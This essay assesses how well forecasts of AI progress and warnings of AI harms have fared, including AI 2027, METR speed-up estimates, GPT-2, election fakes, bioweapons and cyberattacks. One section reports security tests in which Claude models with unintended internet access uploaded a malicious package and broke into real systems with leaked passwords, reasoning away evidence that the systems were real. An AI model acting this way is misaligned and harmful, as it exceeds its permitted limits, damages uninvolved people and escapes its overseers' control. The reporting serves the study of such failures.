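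In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future. He wrote a plausible 2022, then a 2023 that could plausibly follow from it, and so on. He reviewed the results with an interviewer in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026).

The technical predictions have held up very well. Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while working on a problem, then to work in groups that check one another's output. He called these groups "bureaucracies", and people now call them agent frameworks. For 2025 he wrote that "making models bigger is not what's cool anymore", and that the interesting work would be letting them run for longer. He says he reasoned from what the technology of 2021 could obviously do next, and was lucky with the exact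 years.

His predictions about how people would use AI were less accurate. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet, so that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology. That hasn't happened. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse because new factories were late.

He also underestimated some developments. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, but told Collier that the number was already in the billions. He cited his prediction of no self-driving cars as evidence of his restraint, but that prediction was too pessimistic, since Waymo was operating in several cities.

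Collier calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". That is fair for the technical part, but nobody graded every claim in the story, as volunteers did with Kurzweil's predictions. Kokotajlo says that a full story is bound to get "a whole ton of things wrong".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would do the work of an AI researcher, and based this on two trends. Computing power for training was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added about as much again:

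10^0.5 × 10^0.5 = 10

So the effective computing power behind the best models would grow about tenfold a year. Both trends seem to have roughly held, and companies have invested even more than he expected. He also outlined a scenario in which annualized revenue reached about $100 billion by mid-2026. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic reached that rate by July.

Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his prediction that open models, which anyone can download, would fade as American companies guarded their methods. In mid-2026, Chinese open models were only about three to six months behind the best closed ones. This also weakens his case for having the government help lock down the laboratories, because a secret that lasts six months gives a country much less of an advantage than one that lasts for years. His other big predictions, automated research by 2027 and a government AI project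 by 2027 or 2028, are still unresolved.

### AI 2027 and its pace

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It became famous, and Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding early in 2027, then AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one of the two endings, people slow down in time, and in the other the companies race ahead and the machines eventually kill nearly everyone.

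The team's stated goal was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to check the scenario against events. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later, which the title does not make clear. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 before publication, and that they left the story in 2027 partly because it would have been "annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures they considered would be slower.

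AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reduces the team's numerical predictions to a "pace of progress" multiplier. In an invented example, a quantity doubles in eight months in the scenario, from April to December 2025, but takes twelve months in the real world, until April 2026. The multiplier is 8 ÷ 12, or about 0.67. A multiplier of 1 means the real world is progressing as fast as the scenario, and 2 means it is progressing twice as fast.

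The multiplier also gives a new date for anything later in the story:

new date = start + (date in the story − start) ÷ multiplier

The story starts in April 2025 and reaches automated coding about 1.75 years later, around the beginning of 2027. At the end of 2025, the team estimated that overall progress was moving at about 0.65 times the story's pace. At that rate, automated coding would arrive around December 2027 (2025.25 + 1.75 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 2027.9). By the summer of 2026 the estimate had risen to about 0.75, which moves the date to roughly July 2027. Both dates assume a constant pace, which the team doubted. In February 2026 they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, so they placed the story's events from automated coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

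Some of the individual measures were well ahead of the average and others well behind:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
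| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The team's forecast of how long a coding task AI could finish, as METR measures it, can be judged a success or a failure depending on the comparison. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in their published graph, because the graph contained an error. Readers in April 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 seems the fairer measure of the team's public forecast.

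The team got the figure of 0.65 by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the fifteen individual predictions gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84, but seven of them were about computing power, and the team didn't want that subject to dominate. This choice made the team's record look worse, which counts in their favour.

The rise from 0.65 to 0.75 is less reliable. For the August 2026 grading, AI Futures Project dropped some older predictions, including the test scores for mid-2025, one of which had been far off. Dropping them may explain part of the apparent acceleration. The team gives a range of 70 to 90 per cent, depending on the measures and the method.

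Its least accurate numerical forecast was of public concern: as in the AI Digest survey, the forecasters expected people to worry about AI much sooner than the polls showed. The team thinks it may have picked a bad poll, since people seem to talk about AI far more than they did a year ago. In the story, the Chinese government had also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026 and made computing power a top priority, but there is no sign of this. The leading American companies also lack the security that OpenBrain has in the story.

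The authors gave themselves these marks, but outsiders have reached similar ones. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. Five months of predicted progress therefore took six, which gives a multiplier of about 0.83, though these were the easiest predictions to get right.

Steve Newman was more critical on his blog, Second Thoughts. He argued that the most important prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that the team's own figure for this was only 17 per cent. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland replied that they now think they overestimated the effect at the start, which is the main reason the figure was so low. They said the speed-up was growing about as fast as they expected, but from a lower starting point. Newman corrected his article, but he still had a point, since a speed-up that starts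 lower will take longer to matter.

The good record of *AI 2027* so far is little evidence that its ending is right. One of Newman's readers described it as two stories, one in which life goes on fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which everything then changes at once. Someone could be right about the first and completely wrong about the second. Newman thinks that people who expect an intelligence explosion and people who don't will disagree little about events until AI is already very capable. Lifland objected that some useful evidence should appear before then, though he agreed that it may not be obvious.

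Marcus objected in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that AI 2027 reads like a thriller. The writing does resemble one, but the story's revenue figures were still too low.

### The authors' changing dates

The authors have moved their own dates repeatedly. The table gives the median date for an "automated coder", an AI that the leading company would keep even if it had to dismiss all its human programmers:

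| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

They had moved their dates later during 2025. Scores on software tests rose more slowly than they had expected, and in a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools. Other forecasters also moved their dates later. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explained that unusually fast progress in 2025 had seemed quite possible beforehand but hadn't happened.

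The dates moved earlier again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, pointed to new models that could finish longer coding tasks. They now estimated that the length of these tasks doubled every four to four and a half months, instead of every five and a half. Claude Code's revenue had also reached a rate of $2.5 billion a year, nine months after its release.

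Kokotajlo made another change that was more a matter of judgement and involved no new measurement. He had thought that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings in task length (log₂ 3), which at four months each brings the date forward by about six months.

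By August the team had a method it liked better. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how many times faster programmers work with AI. Kokotajlo's best guesses were that they worked twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

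5 months × log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 21 months

That points to May 2028, but the date depends on the starting speed-up, which nobody knows. In an Anthropic survey, employees estimated that AI sped them up about fourfold on average, which would give September 2027. METR's latest study measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030, more than two and a half years after the date based on the survey.

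The team found it "somewhat encouraging" that this method, the task-length method and one based on revenue all gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The agreement is less encouraging because he chose the inputs to all three by hand. The team admits that it may have leaned towards its existing views without noticing.

In the same update, they said their forecasts now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a sensible way to study the technology, but it makes the forecasts harder to score, because a forecast won't have failed if its date passes after governments or companies deliberately slow development.

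### The move to 2027

In November 2026 METR published the results of an eleven-week study of Anthropic, based on staff interviews and internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate comes from a combined score on many tests, which used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29. The report gives a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are.

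METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. One can combine the two figures like this:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

So AI would be making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the world was now five months *ahead* of *AI 2027* on this measure.

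All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than use a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

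This is a very large change in under three months, and much of it rests on one report. In August, the team's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Such a speed-up then seemed to happen, so either the model or the observation may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, but say they couldn't work out exactly where it failed.

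They may be right, but the observation is shaky too. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true acceleration as low as 1.3 times. With AI responsible for 80 per cent of that increase, the speed-up due to AI would be only 1.24 times. Unlike much research, most of the tests in the combined score have clear goals and answers that a computer can check. METR also argued that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the evidence for this, so outsiders can't judge one of the most important steps in the argument.

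Other people moved their dates as well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the report was consistent with what the companies had been saying, and noted that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a potential takeover by AI within six to twelve months. "Potential" is vague, but this is one of the earliest dates that any prominent researcher has given for a catastrophe.

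### Who came closest

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared how the main groups of forecasters had done over the previous 18 months or so. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies had expected too much, and he thought not by a lot. When they promised something within six months, a person who expected it in six to 18 months would have "done pretty well". Todd also counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, even though progress has run at 70 to 90 per cent of the pace it predicted.

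Todd had argued in March 2025 that AI might match people by 2030, so this conclusion supports his own view, but he also includes his own failed forecasts. He gave AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027, and an apparent solution came in September 2026. He forecast that AI would score 23 per cent on a hard programming test at the end of 2026, well above the average forecast, but it reached 53 per cent a year earlier.

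His comparison seems to contradict AI Forecast Ledger, where the famous claims mostly failed, and jessicata's list, where most predictions about 2025 were too high. The results differ largely because the questions did. Panels answered other people's questions about test scores and revenue, while the leaders chose their own subjects and often spoke about whole jobs or AI in general. Todd's ranking is only rough, because the groups never answered the same set of questions. His rule is also quite lenient, since something promised in six months that takes 18 is a year late.

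Gizmodo argued that the leaders were wrong, citing the expert panel in which Todd takes part, but it relied on the 23 per cent figure that the panel's organisers later corrected.

Epoch AI points out that a person can predict fast progress to high scores on AI tests and still give a late date for human-level AI, because they think the scores are weak evidence of how well AI would do the rest of the work people do.

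### Tests, sales and jobs

AI has affected jobs and the wider economy much less than people might expect from its test scores. Todd wrote in March 2025 that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", and so far it has. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, AI assistants were everywhere in 2026, but AI had not produced economic growth there either.

Bolder predictions about work have failed. In 2025 one popular user on X predicted that within six months the AI agent Manus would improve enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs. Radiologists still have work ten years after Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

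People do use AI, and pay a lot for it. According to Todd, it assisted with about 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4. Kokotajlo takes the growth in revenue as a sign that businesses are adopting AI quickly, despite anecdotes about difficulties. In Second Thoughts, Newman finds the revenue extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but very low for systems as capable as the test scores imply. He thinks the gap comes from AI's uneven abilities and the difficulty of fitting it into existing work. Kokotajlo and Newman can both be right, because revenue can grow tenfold from a small base and still be small compared with the world's wage bill.

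The forecasts of November 2026 can be tested more directly. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, one of the first effects on jobs should be at the AI companies, where staff are expensive and managers already trust the product. If a company announces such a system but keeps hiring human researchers at the old rate, there will be reason to question its claim.

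## Warnings about particular AI systems and harms

The boldest forecasts of November 2026 can't be tested until 2027, but some critics think that people who warn about AI have already lost their credibility. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem". He said people were starting to ignore their predictions "because systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

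The phrase "crying wolf" comes from the fable of a shepherd boy who lies about seeing wolves until nobody comes when a real one attacks. The blog worldspiritsockpuppet points out that people now use the phrase for anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine, even if they weren't lying.

### A search for false alarms

Soon after Roose's remark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI, looked for the false alarms. The writer collected several versions of the accusation, none of which cited a failed prediction. The writer also asked on Twitter for a specific forecast of AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong, and got no examples. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were on the writer's side of the debate.

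The replies included some embarrassing material. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations in a class that might threaten humanity's existence if their goals were badly wrong. It wanted developers to stop work on any such model that they couldn't prove trustworthy. Meta had already given away a model above the lower limit, and no catastrophe followed. The writer counts this as a bad proposal rather than a failed prediction, which is correct on a strict definition, but the proposal still casts some doubt on the judgement of whoever chose the limit.

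The search could find only warnings that included dates, and people who warn of catastrophe seldom give them. The writer did accept, however, that it will be fair to say the movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years "at the most".

A few false alarms may be worth having anyway. If an alarm would prevent the attack, raising it makes sense whenever

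chance of an attack × cost of the attack > cost of a false alarm

worldspiritsockpuppet imagines an attack that costs a hundred times as much as a false alarm. It is then worth raising the alarm at any chance above 1 per cent, which means putting up with as many as 99 false alarms for each real wolf. The weakness of this argument is that the villagers have to keep coming. If each false alarm made them 5 per cent less likely to respond, the chance of a response after twenty would be down to 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent of what it was.

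### GPT-2

The usual example of a false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write about a page of coherent text, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The company withheld the full model and released a much smaller one.

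OpenAI's wording was milder than the claim people often remember, that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release. The company called its decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for releasing the model, noted this lack of confidence at the time. None of the four misuses involved extinction.

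EFF, an American digital-rights group, made the better criticism that OpenAI hinted at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI later gathered some evidence. By August 2019 it had found that readers thought GPT-2's articles nearly as credible as real news, and more than five other groups had built their own versions. When OpenAI released the full model in November, an outside team had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but said it couldn't know about every threat.

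The warnings can still be judged despite the precaution, because anyone could download the full model after nine months. Jack Clark, who had helped write the announcement and went on to co-found Anthropic, assessed them five years later in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He found that all four misuses had happened, but mostly with far better systems released much later, and that they had mattered less than he expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI hadn't listed, was people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money.

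Clark thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by asking what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the technology. Few groups have OpenAI's skills, so misuse only became common once tools as simple as ChatGPT existed. He also suspects that withholding GPT-2 encouraged others to copy it. The delay could not have achieved much for long, because training costs were falling quickly. By his rough estimate, training a model like GPT-2 cost $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a 200-fold fall, or a halving about every eight months.

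The GPT-2 warning correctly identified the kinds of misuse, but it came too early and exaggerated how much harm they would do. The mistake had fairly minor consequences, since researchers went nine months without access to a model that several of them could build themselves.

### The pause letter and the 2024 elections

No leading laboratory agreed to the six-month pause that the open letter of March 2023 called for. Companies have since released many models stronger than GPT-4, and humanity has survived, so critics count the letter as another false alarm.

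The letter asked for time to make AI safer. It didn't give a date for a disaster or claim that GPT-4's immediate successors would cause one, so calling it a failed forecast misreads it. Someone can still think the request was unnecessary or would have done more harm than good. Clark had turned against worldwide pauses by 2024, partly because his experience with GPT-2 had made him doubt his own sense of timing. The letter's complaint that even developers couldn't reliably control their systems has held up better than its proposal, as the incidents of 2026 show.

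In a World Economic Forum survey published in January 2024, about 1,500 experts ranked false information as the top global risk for the next two years. The Forum's report warned that AI would make the problem worse while billions of people were voting. Some commentators went further and expected AI fakes to decide elections that year.

Days after the Forum's report, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But nobody has shown that an AI fake decided a national election that year. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation on politics and social topics that its fact-checkers rated around major elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone.

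Romania is the hardest case for this view because its constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election in December 2024, and the judges mentioned AI. But the evidence mostly concerned coordinated accounts and undeclared advertising on TikTok, which don't require convincing fakes.

The prediction that fakes would decide the elections is probably the clearest exaggeration among these warnings. Many people said only that fakes *could* decide them, a claim too weak to be proven wrong. What happened in those elections doesn't show that fakes are harmless, since better ones might do more damage in a close election.

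### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Dario Amodei told a US Senate committee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Early evidence went against this prediction. In an experiment RAND published in January 2024, teams planning a biological attack with chatbots did no better than teams with only the internet.

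In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on new models because they could no longer rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This change in risk level surprised forecasters in the AI Digest's survey. By the companies' own assessment, Amodei's warning about capability was roughly on time. No large AI-assisted biological attack has followed.

The warning about attacks is much harder to judge, because safeguards may have stopped someone, nobody may have tried, or people with the right instructions may have failed at the laboratory work. Open models may eventually help show which explanation is right. They are only months behind the best closed ones, and attackers can easily get around the safeguards on older ones. If anyone can download a model with the relevant abilities for several years and there is still no attack, the companies' safeguards will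 be a poor explanation for the lack of one.

### Cyberattacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has made unusually precise forecasts about AI and hacking. It uses set phrases for ranges of probability, so "almost certainly" means at least 95 per cent, "highly likely" means 80 to 90 per cent and "unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent. The table draws on two NCSC publications, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025).

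| Made | Forecast | Likelihood | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | January 2026 | Probably right, but hard to measure |
| May 2025 | AI increases attacks by improving existing methods, rather than creating new ones | Highly likely | 2027 | On course |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks, from start to finish | Unlikely | 2027 | Depends on the meaning of "advanced" |

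The 2024 forecast doesn't specify how large an increase in attacks to expect, and attacks can become more common for reasons unrelated to AI.

The forecast about automation has held up less well. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes JadePuffer, a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's files and demands payment) run by an AI agent. The agent took 31 seconds to rewrite its attack code and continue. But it may have made up the bitcoin address for the ransom, and it scrambled the victim's data irrecoverably. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation, a hacker gave an agent almost no instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a decades-old type of flaw in how the system handled database queries. Both attacks were largely automated, but neither was especially advanced.

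In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could transform hacking and defence within months rather than years. By 22 September, software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A critic could easily have called the warning another false alarm.

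Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combined software built for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the results ranged from outages to attackers taking over systems.

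The change was milder than the word "transform" suggests. The agency found that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability that a typical hacker lacked. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough, and could run without breaks. They were also noisy, so defenders could spot them fairly easily. The agency cautioned, however, that future tools may be stealthier (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

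Old methods can do a lot of damage when they become easy to use. A forgotten password that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms blame AI for more attacks than they can handle, though others disagree.

The NCSC's tone has become more urgent. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaws. The agency responded on 1 December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). A few weeks earlier, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) had warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, or by late 2028. Whether that forecast has already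 come true depends on what counts as an attack. Under a loose definition it has, because the FBI has warned that hackers are using one of the new tools against energy and telecoms companies. If an attack has to cause a blackout, the forecast is still open.

Some precautions make it impossible to know what would have happened without them. In June 2026 the White House effectively barred Anthropic from offering Claude Fable 5 outside the United States, and the company withdrew the model entirely. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, cites sources who said that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about the model with officials. Nobody can say whether the withdrawal prevented any attacks.

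### Models that broke into real systems

The incidents of 2026 came closer to the older warnings about machines escaping control, because nobody intended the attacks. Over the summer, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. Most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

Anthropic has published the most detail. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four incidents. In each test, a Claude model had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's computer. Its instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a partner company had set up the test wrongly, and the model did have internet access. The models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public products.

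The model Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It needed an email account to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install software. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, failed, and then found a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

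Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Researchers tested that belief by rerunning the model from points midway through the incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier steps were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

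Two other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company, but assumed it had permission because the company shared the fictional one's name. An internal research model concluded that it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It eventually noticed the error and stopped, but in most of the researchers' reruns it carried on.

The computer in *WarGames* also couldn't tell a game from the real thing. Mythos 5's behaviour is more troubling because it had good evidence of the difference and explained it away. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and admits that its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

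These incidents are a mild version of what Wiener warned about in 1960, a machine pursuing its assigned purpose by means nobody wanted. They resemble *The Terminator* much less, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the task, no cooperation between models and no attempt to hide evidence. The attacks were also possible only because a wrong network setting meant the models' computer was not properly isolated. That is only partly reassuring, because people routinely connect AI agents to the internet on purpose. The AI Security Institute did so in a test of Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

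### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that warns about its product also advertises it, because a model that can flood the internet with propaganda must write well. In 2019, MIT Technology Review found AI researchers divided over whether OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was a smart precaution or a publicity stunt. According to Fortune, OpenAI had demonstrated the model to a few chosen news outlets, which made headlines very likely. Clark remembers people calling it "weird marketing for a trinket".

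The charge came up again in July 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) appeared nine days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta paraphrased Anthropic's announcement as a boast: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3."

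Anthropic's September assessment would be strange advertising. In July the company had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures and that Claude seemed to have believed it was in a simulation. In September it replaced that explanation with a worse one, that its model was reckless and its own tests had missed the problem. It published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to let METR investigate, with access to staff and confidential information. Fear of a model's abilities can also reduce its maker's sales, as it did in June when Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5.

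Similar warnings come from sources that don't sell AI models, including the NCSC. Security companies are less independent than they may appear, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe. But a warning can be both sincere and profitable, as with Feigenbaum's campaign about Japan.

Companies sometimes publish too little evidence for outsiders to check their warnings. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its coding agent for espionage. The security blog mbgsec (2025) objected that the report contained none of the technical traces other investigators would need, and asked why Chinese hackers would use an American service when they had plenty of Chinese models. A year later, the security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to AI agents, some of which run on Chinese models such as DeepSeek. That supports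 Anthropic's general warning about AI-run attacks, but outsiders still can't check its claims about the Chinese hackers.

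## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Most warnings about AI are too recent or too vague to score. Forecasts about ordinary technologies are easier to check, because many of their target dates have passed and several teams have scored them in large batches. The share they judged correct ranges from 14 to 76 per cent, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each team counted as a success.

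### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 the American nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each innovation on a five-point scale, on which 1 was "Bingo" and 3 was "Not Yet". About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

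About 80 per cent of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, but no more than half were right in any of the other eight fields, which included health, materials and transport. The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. It gave its worst to human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive missile defence. Albright suggests that computing was easier to forecast because its steady improvement and falling cost were already visible in 1967. Some of those forecasts may also have been easy. Large companies already had computers, so "pervasive business use of computers" was fairly likely.

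Getting 45 out of 100 right is respectable for forecasts 33 years ahead, but Kahn and Wiener expected to do far better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates. Muehlhauser, in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (2016), considered whether they meant something weaker and decided they probably didn't. They also gave a list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities from 17 to 83 per cent, so they must have put the main list above 83 per cent. If they gave each of the 100 a probability of 92.5 per cent, their Brier score was

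0.45 × (0.925 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.925 − 0)² ≈ 0.47

which is nearly twice as bad as answering 50 per cent to everything.

Futurists who review their own work report better results. On his blog Hinesight, Andy Hines writes that his and his colleagues' forecasts were about 67 per cent accurate, and that he found rereading Albright's paper sobering.

### Military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, assessed 81 forecasts from the 1990s, mostly for 2020, and found them 76 per cent accurate on average. The forecasts came from five sources, including a news magazine, a think-tank report and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Between four and ten senior Army scientists rated each forecast, giving partial credit to those that were partly right. A technology didn't have to be in wide use to count, as long as a country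 had built a system that passed its tests, a company was selling it, or an army was at least trying it out.

Forecasts about information were more accurate here too. Those on sensors, networks and electronic warfare averaged 87 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for weapons, vehicles and protection. The lowest average, 50 per cent, was for weapons that fire at a visible target, such as lasers and electromagnetic guns.

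The overall figure probably overstates the forecasters' accuracy. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to assess, but they kept some very safe ones, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield". One source on their list said that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun and another said that no aircraft or ground vehicle would, so one of them was almost bound to be right. On the other hand, Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so a writer who had said that something was possible if research went well could be marked simply as wrong.

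They also give a figure of 89 per cent, reached by counting as correct any forecast that pointed to a promising area of research where work continues. A forecast of cheap fusion power by 1980 would count as correct by that standard, even though the power never arrived, because fusion research continues.

### Forecasts that had to get the date right

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, were much stricter about timing. They counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted year, on either side of that year. For a 1990 forecast about 2000, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 per cent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

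The rule used by Fye and colleagues counts early arrivals as failures. Suppose someone in 1990 forecast a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast as true because the device existed by 2020, but Fye and colleagues would mark it as false because they would accept only an arrival between 2011 and 2029. The 76 per cent and the 14 per cent therefore measure different kinds of accuracy.

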